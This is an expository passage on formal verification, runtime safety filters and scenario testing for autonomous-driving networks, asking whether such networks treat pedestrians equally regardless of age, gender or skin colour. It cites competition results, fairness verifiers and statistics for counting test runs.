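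Each neuron can reach 14, so bound propagation gives a minimum of 1 − 1.4 − 1.4 = −1.8. But the two neurons cannot both reach 14 at once, because x₂ would have to be both 1 and −1. The true minimum is −0.6. A condition that y stay above −1 would therefore hold, but these bounds could not prove it.

The solver α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, reduces this error in three ways:

1. It bounds each neuron by linear functions of earlier values instead of fixed numbers, which preserves some of the connection between neurons.
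2. It adjusts the slopes of these functions to make the final bounds as tight as possible.
3. If the bounds are still too loose, it picks a neuron whose state is uncertain, treats the active and inactive cases separately, and repeats the process for each. Researchers call this branch and bound.

### What solvers can handle

*First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) describes the first competition, held in 2020, which used five benchmarks based on ACAS Xu, handwritten digits and tiny photographs. The 2026 competition had 30 benchmarks with 3,618 problems, some of them related to driving. The table shows the results of α,β-CROWN.

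| Task of the network | Problems | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising German traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Finding objects in images of 52 × 52 pixels | 72 | 66 | 0 |
| Drawing a car ahead and estimating its distance | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 34 | 16 |

The traffic-sign problems tested whether small changes in pixel values could change the network's classification. The solver found such a change in 36 of 45 cases and could not prove that none existed in the other nine. The object detector did better, but its makers had replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one.

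The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights), and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. But some of these properties allow only one pixel to change, and a small input set can make even a large network feasible to verify. Transformers, a type of network common in recent driving software, are harder to verify. The competition's two image transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters each, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties.

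Driving networks can have billions of weights. Their inputs are also much larger than the 150,528 numbers that VGGNet-16 takes. Tesla's Elluswamy put thirty seconds of driving input at about two billion tokens, which is over 13,000 times as many, even if each token were a single number.

Developers can train a network so that its properties are easier to prove, but the training makes it less accurate. One network in the competition classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly, and solvers could prove that 66.0% would stay correct if every pixel value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, the corresponding figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Few manufacturers would accept such a loss of accuracy in a pedestrian detector.

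Solvers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN and 94 incorrect or unsupported ones for NeuralSAT. On adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 problems and refuted the other 16, while two other solvers refuted 17. At least one problem was therefore both proved and refuted. The organisers did not penalise any solver, probably because the violation was smaller than the 0.0001 they allow for rounding.

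Rounding matters outside competitions too. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) notes that many solvers treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, while the computer that runs it rounds every result. An authority that accepts a proof would therefore need to know which arithmetic the solver assumed, and would ideally receive a proof that a separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues list such proofs as a long-term goal of the competition.

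### Why invariance needs a joint proof

Trait invariance concerns pairs of scenes that differ only in one person's trait, so a proof has to cover two runs of the network. A network with a single neuron shows why a solver should analyse the runs together:

brake = max(0, 2 − 0.5d + 0.1a)

Here d is the distance to a pedestrian, from 0 to 4, and a is 0 for an adult and 1 for a child. Suppose the specification allows a difference of up to 0.15 between the two.

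If the solver bounds the two outputs separately, it gets a braking range of 0 to 2 for the adult and 0.1 to 2.1 for the child. These ranges allow 2.1 for the child and 0 for the adult, so they prove only that the difference is at most 2.1. But those two values occur at different distances, 0 for the child and 4 for the adult, whereas invariance compares two people at the same distance.

A joint analysis uses one distance for both copies and subtracts:

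(2 − 0.5d + 0.1) − (2 − 0.5d) = 0.1

Neither sum falls below 0 in the range, so max(0, z) leaves both unchanged and the difference is exactly 0.1. The policy is not exactly invariant, but the difference is within the tolerance of 0.15.

The solver could also improve the separate bounds by dividing the distances into n equal pieces, which lowers the bound on the difference to 0.1 + 2/n. It would need 40 pieces to prove the tolerance of 0.15, while the joint analysis needs none. If a network had ten inputs and each needed 40 pieces, the solver would have to check about 10¹⁶ combinations.

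The same idea works in deeper networks. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs two copies of the network side by side and tracks the difference between each pair of corresponding neurons. In the linear steps the constants cancel, as the 2 does in the example. A ReLU can shrink a difference but cannot enlarge or reverse it. When the bound is too loose, the method branches on whether a difference is positive or negative, instead of on the state of a single neuron.

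Fukuda and colleagues tested this on networks with 305 to 9,518 neurons. For traffic-sign recognition, tracking differences without branching solved 9 of 117 problems, and branching solved 33 more, with time limits of up to two hours. On the aircraft networks, branching on differences solved 67 additional problems, while branching on single neurons solved at most 12. On a network for small photographs, branching on differences solved fewer problems than the older approach. The image pairs in these tests differed by at most 3 steps out of 256 per pixel, much too little to make a young pedestrian look old.

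Until recently, the standard file format for such problems allowed only one network per problem. Engineers had to merge two copies of a network into a single file, so they verified a different file from the one they deployed, and solvers could not share bounds between the copies. The new format by Roy and colleagues lets engineers declare that two networks in a problem are the same.

The new format can also refer to values inside a network, which may help with the causal version of non-discrimination, where a trait may affect forecasts but not how much a life counts. If engineers can find where the network holds the forecast, a problem can require both copies of the network to have the same forecast at that point. But if the two forecasts never match exactly, the property holds trivially. To rule this out, engineers would still have to cut the network at that point and set the forecast and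 the trait separately.

### What fairness verifiers have achieved

Researchers have studied invariance most closely in networks that make decisions about people, where it is called individual fairness. *FairQuant*, by Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), certifies that a network gives the same answer to any two people who differ only in a protected attribute such as gender.

One example is a hiring network that uses an interview score from 1 to 5, gender, and zero to five years of experience. This gives 30 pairs of a woman and a man with the same score and experience. The method calculates one output range for the women and one for the men. If the ranges do not show whether both people in each pair get the same decision, it divides the applicants into smaller groups. It certifies the 12 pairs with scores of 4 or 5 and then the 6 pairs with a score of 3, for a total of 60% of all pairs. The remaining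 pairs include a real violation, in which a woman with a score of 1 and three years of experience gets an offer and the equivalent man does not.

Separate ranges work here because the network only decides yes or no. If both ranges lie above the threshold, everyone in the group gets an offer, even if the women's scores are much higher than the men's. A driving policy outputs a path, and two paths can both avoid a pedestrian while leaving very different gaps. Its proof must therefore bound the difference between the gaps directly.

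A certified percentage is a share of the possible combinations of attributes, regardless of how often each occurs. A driving policy could therefore be invariant in 99% of possible scenes and still discriminate in the remaining 1%, which might include every crossing outside a care home.

Kim and colleagues found that an earlier verifier, *Fairify* (2022), could certify only networks with up to about 100 neurons. It often reached its 30-minute limit on problems that their method finished in seconds. They tested both on networks trained on four well-known tabular datasets, covering bank marketing, credit risk, income and reoffending.

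More recent methods change the network instead of only checking it. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) describes how to train classifiers that are guaranteed to be individually fair. Ma and colleagues repair an existing network. They first adjust its earlier layers so that similar people produce similar internal values, then calculate a change to the last layer that guarantees equal decisions for chosen people and everyone similar to them. The repair also removed about 93% of the unfairness across the whole input space, but this figure is measured rather than guaranteed.

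All these methods benefit from tabular data, where a solver can change the value for gender or age and leave the other values alone. Camera images don't store gender or age as a separate value that a solver could change in this way.

### No formula for an older pedestrian

Formal verification requires a precise mathematical statement of what a system should do, and *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023) lists this requirement among the main obstacles for artificial intelligence. Such a statement is easy to write for small disturbances, because the input set can contain every image whose pixel values differ from a photograph's by at most 2 steps. Nobody has a comparable formula for the set of images that show the same scene with an older pedestrian.

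Suppose a pedestrian fills an area of 80 by 30 pixels, or 7,200 numbers at three colour values per pixel. If the input set lets each number change by up to 2 steps, it contains no images of older pedestrians. If the numbers can change freely, the set contains older pedestrians but also children, litter bins and empty road. A good policy responds differently to these, so a proof of invariance over this set would fail. No limit between these extremes isolates older pedestrians either.

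Proving properties can be hard even when an exact formula describes how the input changes. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a camera moves slightly in an indoor scene, and geometry determines how the image changes. The solvers proved up to 93 of 100 properties, but the movements were only around a hundredth of a millimetre.

Engineers can avoid pixels by proving properties of the planner alone, with a list of objects as its input. The policy Li and Okhrin trained received at most eight vehicles and four pedestrians or cyclists. With five numbers per object, that list has 60 entries, which is much closer in size to the problems fairness verifiers solve. Engineers can also specify exactly what may differ between two scenes, such as a pedestrian's height, while position and speed stay the same.

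A proof of this kind does not cover perception. Suppose the perception module estimates the child's distance in the braking example with an error of up to 0.2, and the adult's with none. This error can add as much as 0.1 to the difference in braking, so the total difference can reach 0.2 and exceed the tolerance even though the proof about the planner is correct. Engineers can include such an error in the input set, but they have to measure it first. A child whom the car never detects is missing from the planner's list of objects. In a stack like Waymo's, the proof would also have to cover the embeddings that reach the decoder alongside the readable objects.

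**Generative models.** A second network, G, could draw the scenes. It would take the trait a and a few numbers z for everything else, such as lighting and position, and produce an image. Engineers would join it to the driving policy π and ask the solver to prove

|π(G(z, 0)) − π(G(z, 1))| ≤ δ for every z in the set

This replaces thousands of pixels with a handful of inputs. The competition's car-distance benchmark similarly uses one input for distance and four for the surroundings. Another benchmark joins an image generator to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. Each of its 60 properties requires the steering to stay close to a simple formula, and several solvers proved 59 of them. Neither benchmark involves comparing people, but together they show that solvers can handle a generator joined to a controller.

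The weak point is the generator, which may not draw the right images. If it always gives older people a walking stick, a policy that treats older people without sticks badly could pass. If changing the age also changes the coat, a harmless policy could fail. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025) reports that, because of estimation errors, generated examples are not guaranteed to follow the assumed causal relationships. The car-distance images are also at most 64 pixels wide, while a driving network needs image sequences from several cameras. This approach suits end-to-end networks best in principle, but a proof would currently be better evidence of how a policy handles the generator's images than of how it treats people on the street.

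Developers can try to train the network so that its internal values contain no information about a trait such as gender. In one method, they train a second network to guess a pedestrian's gender from these values, and train the driving network to make the guesses fail. If the values were identical for men and women in otherwise equal scenes, no later layer could treat men and women differently.

Failed guesses are evidence, but not proof, that the trait has been removed, because a better guesser might succeed. The method is also unsuitable for age, which a car needs to recognise to obey the traffic rules on children. For gender and skin colour, removing the trait is a sensible precaution. Developers could also measure how much the internal values change between matched images, then prove that the later layers cannot turn a change of that size into a large difference in steering. The result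 about the later layers would be a real proof, but the measured change would depend on the images used.

Object lists are the most useful of these approaches today, but only for stacks that have them. None of the three proves invariance from camera to steering.

### Checking each path before the car follows it

Instead of proving properties of the network, a developer can also check each path it proposes. The check does not depend on how many weights the network has, and engineers do not have to redo their proofs about the checker each time the network is retrained. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes such a "Supervisor" for planners based on artificial intelligence and tests it on a racing car, but reports that it works less well when other vehicles are moving nearby.

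Christian Pek and colleagues developed an influential online verification method in *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents* (2020). The software calculates every place that other road users could reach if they obey the traffic rules. It accepts a planned path only if a fail-safe path, such as braking to a stop, can follow it without entering any of those places. If the next plan fails this test, the car follows the fail-safe path from the last plan that passed. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) builds a similar check into a larger decision system and also tests whether the car can physically drive the path and whether the path complies with traffic rules.

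Suppose a pedestrian stands 8 metres ahead and 2 metres to the side of the car's path, and the software assumes she can move at 2 metres per second. She could be in the path after one second. At 30 km/h, the car from the earlier braking example needs 8.5 metres to stop, so the check fails. At 20 km/h it needs 4.7 metres, so the check succeeds. The result also depends on the pedestrian's assumed speed. If the software assumes that adults wait at the kerb but children may run, the car slows down only for children, so age affects the filter itself through the forecast of how people will move.

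Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues at the company Mobileye proposed in 2017, replaces detailed predictions with formulas for careful driving. The minimum distance behind another car is

d = v_r · ρ + ½ · a · ρ² + (v_r + a · ρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's reaction time, a is the most it might accelerate during that time, b_min is the least it will then brake, and b_max is the hardest the front car might brake. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. With both cars at 50 km/h, ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared, the distance is about 23 metres. If the rear car guarantees braking of 6 instead of 4, it falls to about 14 metres. The formula is exact, but someone still has to choose the numbers.

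Researchers also translate traffic rules into temporal logic, so that software can check them. The German rule on overtaking cyclists in towns becomes

always (overtaking a cyclist in a town → gap ≥ 1.5 m)

Rules that contain numbers are easy to translate into verifiable constraints, but a duty to drive at a suitable speed or take extra care is harder to translate because a programmer has to turn "suitable" or "extra" into a threshold that parliament never set.

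Filters of this kind can enforce several of the commission's rules:

| Requirement | What the filter would reject |
|---|---|
| Rule 5: avoid dilemma situations | A path that leaves no safe way to stop |
| Rule 7: people before property | A path that endangers someone when another would damage only property |
| Rule 9: no sacrifice of uninvolved people | A swerve towards people on the pavement |
| Rule 9: no offsetting | A swerve that endangers someone who would be safe if the car braked in its lane |

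The filter needs alternative paths to compare for Rule 7, and someone has to define who is uninvolved before it can check the sacrifice rule. All four checks also rely on perception, unless the filter has its own sensors.

The table omits the ban on personal distinctions because the filter examines one path in one scene. In the braking example, if the filter accepted any braking between 1.9 − 0.5d and 2.2 − 0.5d, a network could brake up to 0.3 harder for one person than for another and still pass.

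A developer could narrow the range to a width of 0.15 and replace any output that falls outside it with the nearest permitted value. The difference could then never exceed the tolerance, whatever the network had learned, as long as the range did not depend on the trait. But the filter would determine nearly all of the braking.

If the trait is a separate input, the car can instead run the planner with both a = 0 and a = 1 and use the stronger braking. In the example this is 2.1 − 0.5d for both adults and children, so the result is exactly invariant. The method also has to swap features that go with the trait, such as height. It works less well for steering, because a path that is safer for one person may be more dangerous for another, and it does not work for camera images unless the car can redraw the scene with a different person in it.

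Filters are more useful in the situations that letter (c) covers. When danger to life is unavoidable, no new path passes the check, and the car follows its last fail-safe path. If the software calculates that path only from positions and speeds, the network no longer chooses between the people in front of the car. Their age or gender can then affect the outcome only through perception or the car's earlier driving. The fail-safe path should include steering where there is room, since swerving into an empty lane can avoid a pedestrian whom the car would hit by braking alone.

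## Scenario tests for unequal treatment

Nobody can yet prove trait invariance for a network that drives from camera images, so the evidence has to come mainly from running the network. Ordinary test drives are a poor source because a car could drive for years without meeting a child and an adult in the same place, at the same speed and in the same light. Scenario-based testing creates such encounters on purpose.

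### From a sentence to a test run

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) proposed describing scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a sentence that experts can discuss, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van". A logical scenario turns the sentence into parameters with ranges. A concrete scenario gives each parameter a single value, so that engineers can run it in a simulator or on a test track.

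| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Car's speed | 30 to 50 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Distance when the pedestrian appears | 10 to 40 m | 19 m |
| Pedestrian's speed | 0.5 to 3 m/s | 1.4 m/s |
| Light | Day, dusk or night | Dusk |

Experts can write scenarios from accident data and technical standards, or software can extract them from recorded traffic. Either way, there are far too many to run. Ten parameters with ten values each give ten billion concrete scenarios.

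Random sampling draws the values as often as they occur in real traffic. The failure rate in the tests then estimates the failure rate on the road, but most of the runs are easy. Importance sampling runs the dangerous cases more often, then weights the results by how often those cases occur in real traffic. Suppose pedestrians step out at very short distances in 1% of real encounters. Only about 10 of 1,000 random tests would include this. A tester can run 500 such cases instead, and if the car fails in 50, they contribute 10% × 1% = 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

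Adversarial search starts with one scenario, changes it slightly and keeps the changes that bring the car closer to failing. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes such a search on Baidu's open-source driving software, Apollo, and compares it with random testing, which doesn't use results from earlier runs. A search can find failures quickly, but it doesn't show how common they are. This matters less for trait invariance, because a single pair of runs can disprove it. To look for discrimination, the search would have to keep changes that increase the difference in how the car treats two people, rather than changes that make the scenario more dangerous.

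Every test also needs a pass criterion. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, compared three: the car does not collide, it always stays at least one second from a collision, and it never needs to brake close to its limit. They applied these to simulated drivers in 1,663 situations recorded on German motorways, and to versions of the same situations simplified to a few parameters. The choice of parameters significantly changed which runs failed. It could also matter in pedestrian tests. If a scenario gives each pedestrian one constant speed, no pedestrian hesitates, and the test will miss a car that handles hesitant older people badly.

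Coverage measures how much of the operational design domain, or of a logical scenario's ranges, the tests have reached. If testers divide four parameters into five bands each, there are 625 combinations, and tests in 500 of them give 80% coverage. But coverage counts only the parameters testers chose, so if they leave out age, they can reach 100% without running a test that includes a child. According to *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025), most scenario generators based on generative AI leave out diversity among vulnerable road users.

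### Scenario catalogues

PEGASUS, a German project of manufacturers, suppliers, certification bodies and research institutes, turned these ideas into a common method. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) summarises its steps. Engineers derive logical scenarios from traffic data and expert knowledge, set requirements and store both in a database. They then test the vehicle, running ordinary scenarios in simulation and critical ones on a test track, and compare the results with the claims in its safety argument. The database describes each scenario in six layers, from the road's geometry to digital information such as maps. The fourth layer covers pedestrians, vehicles and other moving objects.

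The international standard ISO 34502, published in 2022, also sets out a scenario-based framework for evaluating safety. It applies to limited-access highways, where pedestrians are rare, so it offers little direct help with the personal-features rule.

PEGASUS planned a common database that resembles the central catalogue the Ethics Commission recommended in Rule 18. But the commission wanted a neutral body to hold the scenarios, and PEGASUS's partners included manufacturers and suppliers. EU law has a minimum set of traffic scenarios for type approval, which *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval of Automated Driving* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) lists among the elements of the compliance assessment. This required minimum differs from the collection Rule 18 suggests, which would grow with what cars encounter on the road.

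Even with a complete catalogue of real encounters, testers would have to add a second version of each one, with a different person in it, to test Rule 9.

### Running the same scene twice

Most tests compare the car's behaviour with a correct answer, which genuine dilemmas do not have. Metamorphic testing instead compares the outputs for two related inputs. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes it as a way to test driving software when the correct output is unknown. For example, a tester who does not know how far a car should swerve can still require it to swerve equally far for a man and a woman.

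A test of the personal-features rule could work like this:

1. Run a concrete scenario with an adult pedestrian.
2. Restore exactly the same starting state, replace the adult with a child and run it again.
3. Compare the two paths, the moments when braking begins and the impact speeds.
4. Run the adult version again to see how much the car's behaviour varies by itself.
5. Repeat this for many concrete scenarios.

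Testers need all three measurements. If they recorded only impact speed, they would miss a car that stops three metres short of adults but ten centimetres short of children, and if they recorded only braking onset, they would miss a car that brakes equally early for both groups but steers towards one of them.

The tester also has to decide what to replace. A realistic child differs from an adult in both appearance and movement, so either could cause a difference between the two runs. Testing all four combinations of appearance and movement separates their effects. The table gives hypothetical times from the start of braking to the moment the car would reach the pedestrian.

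| | Adult's movement | Child's movement |
|---|---|---|
| Adult's appearance | 1.5 s | 2.1 s |
| Child's appearance | 1.7 s | 2.4 s |

The car brakes 0.9 seconds earlier for the realistic child than for the realistic adult. Appearance alone accounts for 0.2 or 0.3 seconds, and movement for most of the rest. Pairing one figure's appearance with the other's movement is less realistic, since few adults move like a six-year-old, and a network might react to the mismatch. For gender or skin colour, testers can keep the movement the same.

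A car may treat someone who looks like a child differently because it predicts that the person will run, not because it gives the person's life a different weight. Letter (c) of the German statute probably allows such a forecast. Testers can reduce the influence of these forecasts by choosing scenarios in which nobody can get out of the way, such as a child and an adult sitting on benches half a second before impact. The forecasts for both should then be nearly the same, so any remaining difference in treatment is more likely to come from detection, an estimate of how easily each person would be injured, or a weighting of their lives.

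If the car has to choose between two people, the tester should also swap their positions. Suppose two cars produce these results:

| | Child on the left, adult on the right | Adult on the left, child on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | Hits the child | Hits the adult |
| Car 2 | Hits the adult | Hits the adult |

Car 1 always steers left, whoever is there, while car 2 steers towards the adult. A tester who ran only the first arrangement might conclude that car 1 discriminates against children and could not tell whether car 2 discriminates.

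### Published experiments

Very few researchers have published such tests of a complete driving system. The closest example is *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which cites the German rules and requires a car to behave identically in two scenarios that differ only in a protected attribute, such as age, gender or skin tone. The researchers tested the driving software built into VTD, a commercial simulator. In one scenario, a woman stood on a zebra crossing in front of the car and a girl stood in the lane to the left. The car started at 100 km/h, too fast to stop in time, and hit the girl more often than the woman.

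This is weak evidence of discrimination because the woman and the girl stood in different places. A car that swerves left to avoid whoever is ahead would produce the same result. Tang and colleagues describe a clear trend but give no counts, and their example does not follow their definition, which compares two separate runs. In another scenario the car hit a pedestrian instead of a boar. That looks like a violation of Rule 7, but the software may not have distinguished between the two.

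A German authority could not adopt all of their tests. One test requires the car to hit the people in whichever lane has fewer of them, so a car could pass the test by swerving away from three people and towards one, which Rule 9 forbids.

Other researchers edit camera images and compare the paths that a network plans before and after the edit. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) used 615 edited images, 145 of them with an added pedestrian. In its successful examples, adding a pedestrian shortened the planned path or made the car brake. *SparseWAM* (2026) used 400 image pairs for each of four edits, including inserting a pedestrian and turning day into night. Neither experiment changed a pedestrian's age or gender, but the same method could. However, the method tests only the first planned path. The scene doesn't respond to the network's actions, so there is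 no impact speed to compare.

In *Act on What You See*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a network that steers a robot along pavements. They varied only how strongly a pedestrian stood out from the background, and the robot planned a wider detour when the contrast was higher. It did not systematically treat people differently from objects of the same shape in the same position, although the network's internal values contained enough information to tell them apart. A car that behaved like this could give people in dark clothes less room at night without having learned anything about age or skin colour.

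Yoldas and colleagues paired the text descriptions they gave to language models, but not their images, because photographs of different people in the same place under identical conditions are hard to find. One model, Llama-3.1, stopped in at least 99.6% of cases for every disability except paralysis, for which it stopped in 95%, a difference that an average over all pedestrians would hide.

Simulators can produce matched scenes that differ only in the type of pedestrian. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024) used the open-source simulator CARLA to fill a town with one type of pedestrian at a time. The detector found small pedestrians less reliably than large ones, while gender and skin tone made little difference. The largest gap in recall between body sizes fell from 9.45 percentage points in clear weather to 4.95 in the thickest fog. But fog made detection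 worse for everyone, so the smaller gap did not mean that children were safer. The experiment tested only the detector, not how a car would brake or steer.

The best evidence from real cars concerns clothing. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three cars for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. The cars approached an adult dummy at 40 km/h in the dark, and the testers varied its clothes and the street lighting. Across 167 trials, the Subaru hit the dummy in 2% of its runs, the Honda in 84% and the Mazda in 88%. Reflective strips on the limbs help human drivers recognise a person, but the Honda and the Mazda never slowed for a dummy wearing them, although both slowed for the dummy in plain black under some of the same lighting conditions.

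The American motoring association AAA ran a similar test with four cars, described in AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). The results for a Honda Accord at night were:

| Run | Standard clothing | High-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hit at 40 km/h | Hit at 41 km/h |
| 2 | Hit at 18 km/h | Hit at 40 km/h |
| 3 | No collision | Hit at 40 km/h |
| 4 | Hit at 40 km/h | Hit at 41 km/h |
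| 5 | No collision | Hit at 41 km/h |

A Chevrolet Malibu avoided the dummy in three of five runs when the dummy wore high-visibility clothing, and in only one when it did not. Clothing is not one of the personal features in Rule 9, and these were driver-assistance systems that only brake. Still, the tests show that a test track can reveal unequal treatment without access to the car's software. They also show how much results can vary between identical runs.

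### How many runs a test needs

Suppose a tester runs n independent pairs and finds no difference above the tolerance. The true failure rate p may still be above zero. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With 300 clean pairs, the tester can rule out a failure rate above about 1%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean pairs. Even at that rate, a fleet that passes ten million pedestrians a year could treat 1,000 of them unequally.

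The pairs must be independent and come from situations as they occur on the road, or the tester must correct for the difference. Thirty thousand small variations of one street corner provide little evidence about other streets.

Some failures will be random. Suppose a car exceeds the tolerance in 1.0% of pairs even when both runs use the same adult. The question is then whether pairs of an adult and a child fail more often. The same calculation applies to miss rates. To distinguish a rate p₁ from a rate p₂, a tester needs about

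n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases in each group. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing 1.0% from 1.5% takes about 7,700 cases per group. Halving the gap, to 1.0% and 1.25%, raises this to about 28,000.

Matched scenes can reduce the number considerably. Suppose a car misses an adult in 1.0% of scenes and a child in 1.5%. If it misses the child in every scene where it misses the adult, the tester needs about 1,600 matched pairs. If it misses only the child in 0.75% of scenes and only the adult in 0.25%, the tester needs about 3,100 pairs. Pairing helps because it removes differences between scenes, such as lighting, that would otherwise hide the effect of the trait.

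Five runs per version, as in the AAA test, can reveal only very large differences. The Accord avoided the dummy in two of five runs with standard clothing and in none of five with high-visibility clothing. If clothing had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large in about 44% of such tests. With five runs each, the two versions must differ by at least four runs for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

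Testing many traits raises the risk of false alarms. Someone who makes 20 comparisons at the 5% level should expect one false alarm on average, even if the car treats everyone equally. The simplest remedy is to choose the comparisons in advance and divide the 5% by their number, which gives a threshold of 0.25% for each of the 20. This makes small differences harder to detect, so the test needs more runs.

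### Variation between identical runs

In five identical night-time runs, AAA's Toyota Camry began to brake between 1.15 and 1.38 seconds before it would have reached the dummy, with a standard deviation of about 0.09 seconds. With that much variation, a tester would need about 14 runs with each of two kinds of pedestrian to detect an average difference of 0.1 seconds between them, and more than 300 runs with each to detect a difference of 0.02 seconds.

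Testers can repeat a run more precisely in a simulator by fixing the seeds used to generate random numbers. Pathiraja and colleagues still saw slight variation in the CARLA simulator after fixing the seeds. *AutoMT* (2025), a tool that generates metamorphic tests for driving software, repeats each experiment five times and averages the results.

Averages can also hide a difference. Suppose a car always begins braking 1.5 seconds before it would reach an adult, but for children it begins at 1.0 seconds in half the runs and 2.0 seconds in the other half. The average is the same, yet half of the children are in more danger than any adult. Testers should therefore compare the whole spread of results and look closely at the worst runs.

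### Simulated people

Simulated pedestrians often behave unrealistically. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) lists ten crossing behaviours seen in real pedestrians, such as accepting smaller gaps in traffic after a long wait. CARLA's standard pedestrian shows only three of them, while the paper's model shows all ten. The model's pedestrian can stop, walk, run or step back. It misjudges distances slightly, reconsiders every 0.3 seconds and needs about a third of a second to change movement.

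This model is a good starting point, but its eye height of 1.6 metres suits an adult. A simulated child would need a different height and walking speed, and probably different judgement of traffic, all based on observations of real children. If the simulated child is too reckless, a car that gives children too much priority will look as if it is only responding to their behaviour.

Pairing is also harder when pedestrians react realistically to the car. If the car brakes earlier for the child, the child may start crossing earlier, and the two runs then differ for reasons other than appearance. Testers can avoid this by giving both pedestrians a fixed path. They can then run a second set of tests with pedestrians who react, to see whether a small initial difference grows.

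Pathiraja and colleagues could use only one of CARLA's 50 pedestrian models for each skin tone, so a difference in results between two of them could come from a jacket or a hairstyle. Editing real photographs gives more variety, but *SparseWAM* warns that an edit can fail unnoticed, for example by altering the road or another road user. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) limits this risk by changing mainly the face and keeping the clothes, body, pose and background the same. That works for portraits, but at 20 metres a face covers only a few pixels in a driving camera's image, so the edit may hardly affect how the car reacts.

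The most convincing remedy is to repeat some of the simulated pairs on a test track. If the simulator predicts that the car will brake 0.2 seconds later for a child-sized dummy and the real car does so, the other simulated results become more credible. Dummies cannot represent every trait, but they can differ in size, clothing and skin colour. Running all 30,000 pairs on a track would be impractical because it would take 10,000 hours at ten minutes per run.

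### Rare dilemmas

A simulator can produce any number of dilemma situations, but the easiest method, placing the car directly in one, is misleading. Tang and colleagues, for example, placed a car in front of a zebra crossing at 100 km/h. A well-trained policy would rarely get into that position, so its behaviour there may be erratic and have little to do with how it drives on the road.

A better test starts the scenario several seconds earlier and lets the car choose its own speed. Most runs will then end safely. If one pair in 200 leads to an unavoidable accident, a tester needs six million pairs to obtain 30,000 relevant ones. At ten seconds per run, this takes about 33,000 hours of simulated driving, or a day and a half on 1,000 computers running at normal speed. Importance sampling can reduce the number of pairs needed.

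The tester also needs a rule for deciding which accidents were unavoidable. The UN regulation on automated lane-keeping systems offers a model. As de Gelder and Op den Camp explain, it treats a collision as preventable if a simulated skilled and attentive human driver would have avoided it in the same scenario. The regulation applies this test to motorway situations such as a vehicle cutting in. A version for pedestrians would need a simulated driver who can steer as well as brake.

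Ordinary situations such as yielding at a crossing are much more common than dilemmas and easier to test, which is partly why Yoldas and colleagues chose them. Tests of these situations cannot show directly whether a car complies with letter (c), which covers only unavoidable danger to life. But if a car regularly brakes later for one group at crossings, testers have good reason to examine how it treats that group in dilemmas.

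### Updates and familiar tests

A test result applies only to the software version that was tested, because retraining can change a network's behaviour in scenes unrelated to the reason for the update. If a manufacturer gets 10,000 clean pairs from each of three successive versions, the bound for the newest version is still 3 in 10,000, because the earlier 20,000 pairs do not count towards it. The manufacturer should therefore repeat the full set of simulated pairs for every version, and repeat track tests when the simulated results change noticeably.

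Manufacturers can prepare more easily for tests that stay the same. In the standard IIHS test, the child and adult dummies both wear black shirts and blue trousers, as Carrier Management (2025) reported. Kidd and Spivey warn that fixed requirements for dummies may encourage manufacturers to design their software too narrowly, and recommend that testing organisations vary the clothing.

This can happen even if the developer doesn't cheat. Wang, Wu and colleagues trained their pavement robot with 15,236 image pairs in which only a pedestrian's appearance differed, and penalised any difference between the two planned paths. This is a sensible way to discourage a network from relying on age, gender or clothing. But if a car's developer trains on the same pairs that an inspector later uses, the car may treat the people in those pairs equally and still treat others unequally.

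The central catalogue in Rule 18 would have to deal with this problem too. A neutral body could publish the functional and logical scenarios, so that everyone knows what a car must handle, but keep the concrete values and the pedestrians' appearance secret. It would need to replace these secret details regularly, because a manufacturer learns something about them each time it sees which runs its car failed.

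## What type approval checks

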